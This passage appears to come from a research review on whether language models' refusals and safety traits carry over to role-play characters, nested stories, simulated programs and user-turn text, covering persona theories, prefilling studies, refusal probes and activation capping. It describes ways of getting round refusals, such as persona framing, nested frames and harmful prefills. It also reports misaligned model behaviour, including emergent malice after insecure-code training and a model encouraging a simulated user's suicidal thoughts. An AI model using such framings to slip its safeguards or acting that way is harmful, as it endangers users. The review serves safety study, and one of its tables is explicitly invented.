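A pleasant character can do more harm to the reader than a frightening villain if it gives away dangerous information. In the quiz example, a quizmaster might insult the contestants but keep the answer secret, while a kindly teacher might read out "91". A test that scored only how wicked the characters sounded would wrongly rate the quizmaster as the more dangerous of the two.

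Su and colleagues scored how strongly each reply expressed a trait separately from whether it contained usable harmful content. This mattered when they compared their models with an older kind of compromised model, which often began by agreeing to a harmful request and then gave no practical details. Judged by tone alone, those replies would have counted as safety failures.

Jun and colleagues also measured the two separately. They adjusted two models to portray immoral characters more faithfully and used a safety classifier to check every line those characters spoke.

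| Model | Fidelity before | Fidelity after | Unsafe lines before | Unsafe lines after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.39 | 14.38 | 0.30% | 0.69% |
| Mistral Small | 15.78 | 24.38 | 0.22% | 0.50% |

The share of unsafe lines roughly doubled, but more than 99% of lines still passed. Most of the villainy the models had been leaving out was therefore harmless, at least in these scenes. But the characters spoke only to one another, and Jun and colleagues warn that a person could steer a villain played more faithfully towards harmful ends.

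The other fidelity studies did not measure whether the model's output could help someone cause harm. In *ANIMASK*, for example, a character misbehaves by stealing or lying, and neither teaches the reader how to do anything dangerous. How freely a model plays such scenes might therefore not predict whether it would refuse if a user asked the thief for working instructions.

### Characters who play other characters

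Nesting could weaken safety behaviour, because each added frame makes a request look less like the conversations in which the model learned to refuse. Or it might make no difference, if the model responds mainly to what the final text would reveal. Hardly any behavioural evidence distinguishes these possibilities. None of the role-play studies described here measured how safety behaviour changes with the depth of nesting, and Zhang and colleagues left out stories told by a narrator inside another story.

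The nearest comparison is Yi and colleagues' test of two prompt wordings. One was "You are the character of", and the other was "You are playing the role of", which adds a performer between the model and the character. Average scores for acting quality differed by at most 0.06 between the two wordings at any moral level. The test covers only one added layer and did not measure refusals.

Nested characters also appear in the stories by accident. In GLM-4.6's version of the scene with Maeve and Erawan, the model plays Maeve, a queen, who impersonates Erawan's brother. The rater deducted four points because the provocation was too reckless for Maeve. A single score for the whole scene cannot show whether the extra layer of role-play affected the model's caution.

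A tester could extend the quiz experiment to stories within stories by asking for each answer in three ways. The first version asks directly, the second asks for a story in which a teacher reads out the answer, and the third asks for a story in which a teacher tells the class about another teacher who reads it out. All three versions should use the same questions and be about the same length.

As with simulated programs, running every version without the rule would show how often the model leaves out the answer because it failed to follow a deeply nested story.

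## What models write when they are not speaking as the assistant

In the role-play experiments, the characters spoke in the Assistant's usual turn. Researchers can also have a model write text outside that turn, such as the user's side of a conversation or the middle of a document. If safety behaviour appears there too, it is more than a trait of the Assistant character and is more likely to carry over into simulated programs and people.

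### The persona selection model

In what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, the Assistant is one simulated character among many. On this view, pre-training supplies the characters and post-training refines the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the trained model behaves.

Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus published versions of this idea in 2022, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed it in 2023. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) say the earlier view treated the model as a simulator with no identity of its own.

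Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. If the user prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it is no longer a sign of malice, and the model does not become broadly malicious.

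Refusing is also a trait of the Assistant, and a fictional thief or a Python interpreter need not share it. On a strict reading, a model should therefore stop refusing when it writes as anything other than the Assistant. Marks and colleagues describe several observations that are relevant to this.

### A coin flip in the user's turn

The researchers wrote the beginning of a user's message and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. In the message, the user says that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks to request, and the text breaks off just before the result. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Ignoring all other continuations, the probability of the harmless task was

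0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99

The full test paired each of five tasks that Claude had preferred in earlier evaluations with each of five that it had disliked. Each of the 25 pairs appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped because a model might favour the word "heads", which made 50 inputs. Across these inputs, Claude gave substantially higher probabilities to the outcomes it preferred. The base model Anthropic built it from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

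Post-training usually adjusts only the Assistant's words, but here one of the Assistant's preferences affected the model's prediction about someone else's coin. This is a form of carry-over, but it also made the simulation less faithful, since a fair coin should come up heads half the time.

### Which training produces the bias

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 10 harmless and 10 harmful tasks. Each of the 100 pairs appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each. The measure was

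bias = average of P(harmless task) − P(harmful task)

The score is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for a coin that always selects the harmless task. Base models scored near 0, except for the largest, Qwen 2.5 72B, which had a mild bias. The table shows results for six chat models.

| Chat model | Bias | Equivalent probability of the harmless task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 62% |
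| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 63% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 83% |

The bias mostly grew with model size, though Gemma 3 4B slightly favoured the harmful task, for reasons Nguyen could not explain. Nguyen also had each model say, as the Assistant, which task in each pair it would rather do. The more the Assistant disliked a harmful task, the larger the bias in the user's turn tended to be, with a correlation of 0.62 across the six models.

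In OLMo 3.1 32B, the bias was about 0.10 in the base model, changed little after training on example conversations, and rose to about 0.40 after preference training. A sister model trained for reasoning went through the same stages but never acquired the bias. Its preference training compared the reasoning of a strong and a weak model, whereas the chat model's compared replies to users. The bias therefore probably comes from training on how the Assistant should behave. Preference training also nearly halved OLMo's fidelity to immoral characters in Jun and colleagues' role-play experiment, so the two effects may share a cause.

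Another explanation is that post-training teaches a model that users rarely want anything harmful. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had trained further to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance. The users in that training data made ordinary requests, so the training should not have changed what the models expected of users. But the bias in Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 0.62 to 0.11 after either the sports or the finance training. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two kinds of training reversed the bias, to −0.14 and −0.17, and the medical training removed it. The prediction about the user's coin therefore seems to depend on the Assistant's character.

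Many chat models write the user's turn badly, which makes it an awkward place to test a simulation. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message. When the models always chose the most probable token, most of them almost never wrote a plausible reaction. Instead, they often repeated the original question or carried on as the Assistant.

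The models had some of this ability. Qwen3.5-27B never reacted plausibly to its answers to maths problems under this setting, but did so 22% of the time when it sampled tokens more randomly. When the researchers cut off the end of the Assistant's answer, GLM-4.7's rate rose from 1% to 55%. Some of the bias in the coin test may therefore come from models failing to keep the two speakers apart, and the bias might be smaller in a frame they simulate well.

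### Text with no chat formatting

Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making a biological weapon. The text had no chat formatting, so it contained no user or Assistant turns. Claude always changed the subject immediately instead of writing another step. According to Marks and colleagues, post-trained models in general strongly resist writing certain extremely harmful content, even outside the Assistant's turn.

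They do not report how the base model continued the same list. That comparison would be useful because base models sometimes refuse without any safety training. In a discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, the researcher reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the text began with the system prompt of the chatbot Vicuna, though its output was often nonsense. A base model may refuse in a dialogue because a cautious assistant is a plausible speaker there. This explanation fits the weapon instructions less well because they had no speaker.

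By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the harmless text "Please write me a poem about cats", without chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file that combines code and text. It filled in the rest of the file, including the Python version number, instead of writing a poem. Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models usually continue such text much as base models do.

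A model can stop writing as the assistant even during the assistant's turn. When a user's whole message was `{prompt}`, a placeholder that programmers replace with real text, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a Python script of the kind that sends prompts to Claude, rather than asking what the user meant. In other research, chat models asked to repeat one word many times eventually began producing text that resembled their training documents.

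These observations are consistent with the coin flip and the weapon instructions, because the model had nothing to refuse in either the poem or the script. A model can drop the Assistant's voice and still avoid what the Assistant would avoid. But the evidence for this comes from tests of severe harms and strong preferences, not of rules set by a business, such as the quiz company's instruction not to reveal 91.

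### Competing accounts of where a model's values reside

Marks and colleagues compare several accounts of what lies behind the Assistant. In one, the language model is an agent with its own goals, and it plays the Assistant only because doing so serves those goals. In an unusual situation, it might stop playing the Assistant. People who hold this view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

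The opposite account treats the model as a neutral engine that simulates characters with goals but has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues compare it to an operating system. A looser version allows post-training to add a content filter that blocks certain material whichever character is speaking. This filter would be part of the network itself, unlike the separate programs used to check text.

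A third possibility is a router, a mechanism learned in post-training that selects which character speaks. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, the user gets a misleading answer even though neither character lies. In the quiz, a router might similarly select a character who is bad at multiplication.

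In the remaining accounts, something more human lies behind the Assistant. It may be an actor, which is another persona who plays the Assistant. A faithful actor sets personal goals aside while in character, but an unfaithful one lets them distort the performance, like an actor who has Hamlet argue for higher actors' pay. The model may instead simulate an author writing a story with the Assistant as a character, or only the story itself. A helpful character who never planned to change can become corrupt over the course of a story, as happens in the television series *Breaking Bad*.

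Marks and colleagues do not apply these accounts to simulated programs or nested characters. The table therefore lists inferences about what each account would predict if a user asked for content the model was trained to refuse.

| What lies behind the Assistant | Simulated program | Character | Character within a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with its own goals | Withholds the output if the agent objects to it | Withholds the content if the agent objects to it | Same result at any depth |
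| A neutral engine | Gives the output | Acts as that character would | Acts as the inner character would |
| An engine with a content filter | Blocks the output | Blocks the same content | Blocks it at any depth |
| A router | Gives the output unless the request triggers a switch to the Assistant | Stays in character unless the request triggers a switch | Switches less reliably, because the request looks unfamiliar |
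| An actor | Gives the output if faithful, but may alter it if unfaithful | Follows the role if faithful, but may soften it if unfaithful | The same actor plays both roles, so depth matters little |
| An author or narrative | Usually gives the output, because computers in most stories work | Depends on the plot | Depends on the plots of both stories |

The neutral engine can still produce refusals in a chat product. A user who asks a chatbot to simulate a program is asking the Assistant character, which can decline before the simulation starts. The account predicts unrestricted output only once the model treats the text as coming from the program itself. Chat tests may therefore show refusals that would disappear when a developer uses the same model directly as a simulated terminal.

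### Why the observations do not decide between the accounts

The coin flip and the weapon instructions are evidence against the strictest version of the neutral engine account, in which the model would treat the coin as fair and continue the list. The other accounts are harder to tell apart, because the model may be an agent that has absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or it may simulate a narrative and have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Supporters of the engine account can explain the results by "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in all text, whoever is speaking. A content filter could explain the weapon instructions but not the coin flip, because neither "heads" nor "tails" is harmful.

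Marks and colleagues take the poem as evidence against a strong agent behind the mask, since models outside chat usually show no sign of pursuing goals. However, an agent might not care how a notebook file ends. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character a model plays, as one might expect if a single agent played them all, and found no clear sign of any. An internal measure ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones for the Assistant and reversed that order for an evil character. This also counts against a single agent, although a skilled agent might represent each role's preferences to play it well.

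Nguyen says that the coin results do not show whether the Assistant's traits leak into other text or whether post-training has biased the predictor as a whole. Nguyen suggests training models to have different characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. A stricter version would train one network to play two characters, each with its own system prompt. One would prefer gardening tasks and the other maths tasks, and the coin would decide between the two. The bias would come from the active character if it changed with the system prompt, and from the network as a whole if it did not.

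Nguyen also suggests a version of the test in which the coin and the tasks concern other people. In the current version, the Assistant would have to perform whichever task comes up. If the coin still favoured the harmless task when two strangers in a novel flipped it, the bias could not depend on what the Assistant was about to do.

The most informative test of refusals would measure how the refusal rate changes as a tester adds layers to a simulation. A built-in filter should block the same content at every depth. Leakage should weaken gradually as the text becomes less like a chat, and a router should switch abruptly between full compliance and the Assistant's ordinary refusal. The account that posits an agent behind the mask is the hardest to test, because its predictions depend on the agent's goals, which nobody has specified.

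### Objections to the persona selection model

In the public discussion of the model, one critic argued that it explains results only after they are known. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not malicious ones, so if training on such code had left language models well-meaning, the critic said, supporters could have counted that as a success too. Marks replied that the code in the experiment was not typical. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user of the computer access to a file without being asked to. He also pointed out that the trained language model should be compared with the same model before the training, which accounts for how common malice is to begin with.

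The critic conceded that it was harder to explain away another result, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. The broader complaint is still reasonable, since predicting a surprising result supports a theory more than explaining one afterwards. In the coin flip example, the simplest form of the theory would have predicted a fair coin, and leakage is an addition that accounts for the result.

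Another objection is that the Assistant differs from the other characters a model plays. The essay *Role playing vs self modelling* compares it with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy cannot telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and it would meet coding problems and Python interpreters that don't fit his life. The users, tools and files it meets do fit what the Assistant would expect. The essay concludes that training in which a model acts and sees the results should lead it to see itself as the Assistant. One reply was that a rational Kennedy could conclude that something strange was going on, so the evidence need not rule him out as a character.

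Asvin G. and Lindsey provide some evidence that the Assistant has a special status. They measured how uncertain models are about the next token, using entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The researchers had five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's entropy was lowest when it read its own answers. The effect also appeared when the models played pirates or scientists. Llama 3.1 70B's entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read the text as the default Assistant.

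In OLMo 3 32B, this effect first appeared after training on example conversations, and only in the Assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to the user's turn and to text without chat formatting. The coin bias also arose during preference training in a closely related model, which suggests that this stage spreads some of the Assistant's characteristics beyond its own turn. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret their results as the model shifting from simulating the Assistant towards being it. If they are right, more post-training could make safety behaviour carry over further and models less faithful simulators.

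*Clement Dumas's Shortform* suggests a middle position in which the simulator produces the Assistant, but the Assistant also has some power over the simulator. Dumas cites stories by base models in which a character declares that whatever is written in a magic book will come true, and then writes in it. The character's words become part of the model's input, so they do influence what happens next.

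Another commenter asked how the persona selection model handles a system prompt with several overlapping rules, which is common for businesses. If choosing the right rule is part of the Assistant's character, failures should look like poor judgement by someone who is trying to follow the rules. If a separate mechanism makes the choice, the model might drop a rule while staying in character. The quiz company could look for this difference in its logs. Clearer wording might help if the assistant decided that the rule didn't cover a simulated program, but may not if it printed 91 and still called the answer secret.

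## What measurements inside the network show about refusal and roles

When a chat model declines a request, it usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". A Python interpreter never prints that phrase, and a character in the middle of a scene has little reason to say it. If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin a reply, it may have little effect on simulated text, which begins in other ways. Researchers have tested this idea by measuring what happens inside networks as they write. They have also measured how much of the Assistant stays active while a model plays someone else, which the behavioural tests did not settle.

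### Safety training and the opening words of a reply

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama's chat version began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers started the answers of the base models, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers start.

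To find out whether safety training had done this, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model at every token of a harmful answer. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the chat model's probability for a possible next token, q is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. If the two models assign the same probabilities, D is 0. If the chat model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, and the base model reverses these numbers, D is about 1.76.

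The chat models' next-word predictions differed greatly from their base models' for the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and much less afterwards. Once such an answer was under way, the chat models went on to produce harmful content more than half the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this pattern to the training data. People who write example replies do not normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gives training almost nothing to penalise later in the reply. When the researchers added examples that switch from a harmful start to a refusal, the effect of safety training reached further into the reply.

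Later work found the same weakness in newer models, but also found that their activations still indicate harm deep into a reply. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that even Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once a harmful reply was well under way. When they reinserted the tokens that open the Assistant's turn into the middle of the reply, its refusal rate rose above 95%. In open models, a probe on the activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy. A probe on the latest word of the reply was much less accurate.

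The probe learned from labelled examples, so its accuracy shows that the information is present but does not show that the model ordinarily uses it. But Claude's recovery suggests that the start of an Assistant turn prompts a model to reassess what it is writing, and no new turn starts during a long stretch of simulated terminal output.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the weakness to models' broader tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, which could cause failures beyond the opening words. Program output is very regular, so the same tendency might lead a model to complete the output rather than break off to refuse. Tests of simulated execution should therefore include long traces as well as one-line programs.

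*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It trains a model to assess each request before answering. The trained model differs from an unaligned one throughout the assessment, most strongly near the token that records the decision, and the difference then fades. This training moves the effect into the assessment but does not spread it through the answer.

Refusal may also depend heavily on particular parts of the network. Besides attention, each layer of a Transformer contains an MLP, which processes each token separately. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In a pair based on DeepSeek's R1, copying the MLP weights led the model to refuse 19 of 30 harmful prompts, compared with 5 for the attention weights. The MLP weights also made it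 refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while the attention weights made it refuse none. In this pair, strengthening the MLP weights to improve carry-over might therefore increase spillover. In the other pair, based on Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP weights again produced more refusals of harmful prompts than the attention weights did, but the model refused none of the five harmless ones.

It is not settled where safety behaviour is located in the network, because other methods identify different components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites research that traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the units that perform attention within a layer.

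### Refusal during hidden reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, so it has more opportunity to recognise a harmful request. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) examined when four open models settle on a refusal. Three were distilled models, which learn by imitating a larger model's output. These were Qwen3-8B and two models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, one a version of Llama 8B and the other of Qwen 7B. The fourth was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose training included reasoning about safety rules.

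The researchers used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, a model wrote five chains of thought and then five replies after each chain. An automated grader scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If all the replies after one chain score 0 and all those after another score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but 0 within each, so the chain determines the outcome.

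Fixing the chain of thought reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. This was partly to be expected, because a chain may end by stating that the model must refuse. The researchers therefore cut the chains off after each sentence and had the model write the rest again ten times. They did this for 32 prompts per model, chosen because different chains had led to opposite outcomes.

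On these prompts, the distilled Llama model's first sentence often determined whether it refused or complied. In one example about identity theft, it refused every time after an opening that noted that someone was asking for this information, but almost always complied after a similar opening that treated the question as a problem to work out. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards an outcome more gradually. The models differed in size and training, so the comparison cannot show which caused the contrast. The Llama example suggests that presenting a request as a program to trace could make compliance more likely, because tracing a program is also a problem to work out.

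Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, measured refusal in the activations instead. Their probe was a logistic regression, which converts an activation h into a probability of refusal:

P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples and applied it to every token of the chain of thought. They tested several families of reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1's distilled versions, QwQ, Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning.

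In models that often gave harmful answers, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning before the answer begins. The safer models Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short in models with a drop, the drop became smaller and refusals more common.

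The score may not measure an intention to refuse. All the refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests, and the other replies came from ordinary conversations, so a high score could partly reflect a harmful subject. Two interventions support the researchers' interpretation. In the first, they switched off about 3% of the attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, which brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. In the second, they retrained the models on just 700 examples, chosen from about 40,000 because the score had fallen most on them. The distilled Llama model's rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 32% to 5%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. So little training would probably not have been enough if the model had been unable to recognise harm.

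Both studies included the distilled Llama model, and their results are compatible because the attention heads active at the closing tokens draw on the earlier reasoning. The reasoning can therefore largely determine the outcome even if the refusal score changes only at the end. On current evidence, the reasoning usually determines whether these models refuse, sometimes in its first sentence, but a model can recognise harm throughout its reasoning and still comply.

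The written reasoning and the activations also influence each other. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of the same distilled Llama model. This reversed 39% of its refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, and 94% when the model wrote a new chain under the altered activations. When they kept the new chain but stopped altering the activations, 48% of the effect remained.

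Some of a model's choices take shape before it writes any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call a tool by reading its activations before it began to reason. Altering those activations changed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. The result concerns tool use rather than refusal, but it is a reason to start measuring at the end of the prompt.

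When models simulate running a program, they do most of the longer simulations in their reasoning. A model may have to compute a forbidden output there before it can recognise that it is forbidden. It could then withhold the output from its answer or print it anyway, and a tester who read only the reasoning might not be able to tell which it would do.

### How far a persona is from the Assistant

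Refusal signals do not show which character a model is playing, which *The Assistant Axis* measures in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultants and debuggers to ghosts and bards. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to produce 1,200 replies. They discarded replies where the model did not take on the role, then averaged the activations across the rest.

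A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles resembling the Assistant, such as evaluators and consultants. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis directly, as the difference between two averages:

v = μ(Assistant) − μ(other roles)

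A reply's position on this axis shows how far its activations point towards the Assistant. The axis closely matched the main direction in the middle layer of each model, with a cosine similarity above 0.71. Gemma's base model had nearly identical main directions, so pre-training had probably already produced this way of distinguishing characters.

To test how position on the Assistant axis relates to harmful answers, the researchers began 2,750 conversations by assigning a role and asking an unrelated question. They followed each opening with 440 different harmful questions, one at a time. The further the first reply was from the Assistant's end of the axis, the more often the second tended to be harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. First replies near the Assistant's end were rarely followed by harmful ones. The role itself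 also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

Ordinary conversations can also move a model along the axis. The researchers had other models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help but moved away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about whether AI is conscious. In one conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

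The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. A model can therefore return to the Assistant when the subject changes. In one case, Qwen played a broker who traded on inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. A role assigned at the start of a conversation may have less effect later, so a test should include the same request at several points.

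### Limiting movement along the axis

The researchers also tested activation capping, which prevents a model from moving too far from the Assistant. At selected layers, it changes each activation h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula moves an activation at position 6 towards the Assistant by 4 units and leaves an activation at position 12 unchanged. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

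They tested the method on 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions without a persona. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. A 60% cut from even the lowest original rate would leave about 26% of replies harmful.

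None of those ability tests measured how well the models played characters or simulated programs. Qwen still accepted the broker's role under capping, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That may suit a chat product, but a simulated terminal that replaced a command's real result with a safer one would be inaccurate. The cap also moves any activation that falls short of the Assistant's typical position up to that position, so it may weaken harmless portrayals too.

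The three models had no reasoning enabled, and none was a leading commercial system. The axis also seems to measure something other than refusal. Moving models towards the Assistant often made them respond to harmful questions with harmless answers, with only a slight rise in refusals in some models. This fits Zhong and Li's finding that the Assistant and refusal directions are almost at right angles in two small models.

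### What a role keeps from the Assistant

A single axis measures how far a role is from the Assistant, but not which of the Assistant's traits the role keeps. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to investigate which traits remain. These are small networks that break an activation down into a few features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea, such as "dog" or "formal tone".

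The study's main model was Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with 34 layers. The samples were 7,500 replies as the default Assistant, 30,000 replies in one of four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy) and 5,000 story openings. Emotions such as joy or anger were expressed by users in the Assistant and role-play samples and by a character in the stories.

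The researchers strengthened and weakened individual features and observed how the text changed. Eleven features gave other speakers some of the Assistant's traits or identity, for example by making a character offer help, comfort the user or describe itself as an AI. The researchers then repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where nine features had similar effects. The table shows the average percentage of samples in which such a feature was active.

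| Model | Assistant | Role-play | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 83 | 51 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74 | 56 | Less than 0.1 |

In Gemma, the dog and the janitor kept much of what characterised the Assistant. Their own features, such as "childlike" for the dog, appeared mainly in later layers. The Assistant and all four roles shared 24 of the studied features in layer 9 but only 9 in layer 22. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model builds a role on top of the Assistant but builds a story character without it.

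The prompts may explain part of the difference. Many Assistant and role-play samples had the same user message and differed only in the assigned role. A feature that makes the model acknowledge the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. Any speaker would have a reason to respond this way to an emotional user, but the stories had no such user. Researchers could separate the effect of the speaker from that of the situation by having a story character comfort another character who says the same words.

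The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Strengthening most of these features changed how the roles behaved but left story characters unaffected. In Llama, the Assistant sometimes spoke in its own voice. A few features in Gemma's later layers did affect story characters.

Danilov and colleagues also found features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which a model writes as a character instead of describing how it would play one. In Gemma, one such feature was active in 4% of samples from the Assistant, 45% of those from the teacher, and nearly all of those from other roles and stories. Weakening it made characters speak more like the Assistant.

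The researchers then held 12 emotional conversations of ten turns with each model. In Llama, the corresponding feature was inactive at first but reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Llama still repeated safety refusals in three of the 12 conversations, so immersion does not always stop the model from refusing.

The 11 features in Gemma concern traits and identity, not refusal. A role could keep the Assistant's habit of comforting people but lose its caution, and a story without those traits could still omit dangerous details. In the capping experiments, assigned personas made larger models give harmful answers far more often, so retained traits may offer little protection. Claude, however, avoided extremely harmful content even outside the Assistant's turn. The feature study makes it plausible that refusals carry over better to role-play than to stories, but testing this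 would require harmful requests in both forms.

Some evidence from a larger model suggests that Assistant features can affect safety. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" feature in GPT-4o that was strongest at the token that begins each Assistant message, where *Any-Depth Alignment* also found a clear signal of harm. Training on bad advice had made versions of GPT-4o broadly malicious and weakened this feature. Strengthening it again reduced their misalignment scores to below 1%. However, weakening many of the most protective features in the original model made it malicious only to a limited extent. A simulation that suppresses the Assistant may therefore remove some protection without producing harmful behaviour by itself.

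### Measuring refusal while a model simulates a program

None of these studies measured a model acting as a code interpreter. Coding conversations stayed close to the Assistant persona, but a model that explains code is still speaking as the Assistant, whereas a simulated program's output has no speaker.

Researchers could fill this gap by adding measurements to the multiplication experiment outlined earlier, in which they train an open model to decline certain questions in chat. They would calculate a refusal direction by comparing questions the model declines with similar ones it answers, then measure the signal in that direction while it simulates the matching programs. The results in the table are invented.

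| Form of the request | Signal, forbidden answer | Signal, permitted answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Simulated program | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The refusal signal is 5 for the forbidden program and 4 for the permitted one, so most of it comes from the program format. The difference of 1 is only one-sixth of the difference seen in chat. A tester who measured only the forbidden program would greatly overestimate how much of the refusal signal carried over.

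The timing of the signal would help explain any loss. The researchers could measure it at the end of the prompt, after each line of the trace and just before the output. In a long program, the answer 91 may not be available to the model until it completes the relevant calculation. If the signal rises at that line and falls before the output, the model has probably detected the forbidden answer but failed to act on it. If the signal never rises, either the model has not detected that the answer is forbidden or the direction found in chat does not work in a simulation.

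*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas, which can make probes less effective away from the default Assistant. A probe trained on chat could therefore miss information that the model encodes differently when it simulates a program. To check for this, the researchers should train a second probe on simulated programs and see whether it succeeds on new ones where the chat probe fails.

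Researchers could test whether the signal causes refusal by raising it in forbidden programs to its level in chat, much as Gupta and colleagues did for tool calls. A useful result would be more refusals on forbidden programs and no loss of accuracy on permitted ones. If the model also began to refuse or miscalculate permitted programs, the intervention's effects would not be limited to forbidden ones.

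Measuring the Assistant's features at the same tokens would show whether a simulated interpreter resembles a role or a story character. The researchers should test each program in two setups, one where a user asks the Assistant to act as an interpreter and one where the model continues a terminal log. If the Assistant's features are active only in the first, how a developer sets up a simulator could affect its refusals even when the program is the same.

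## Where safeguards can act and how well each has worked

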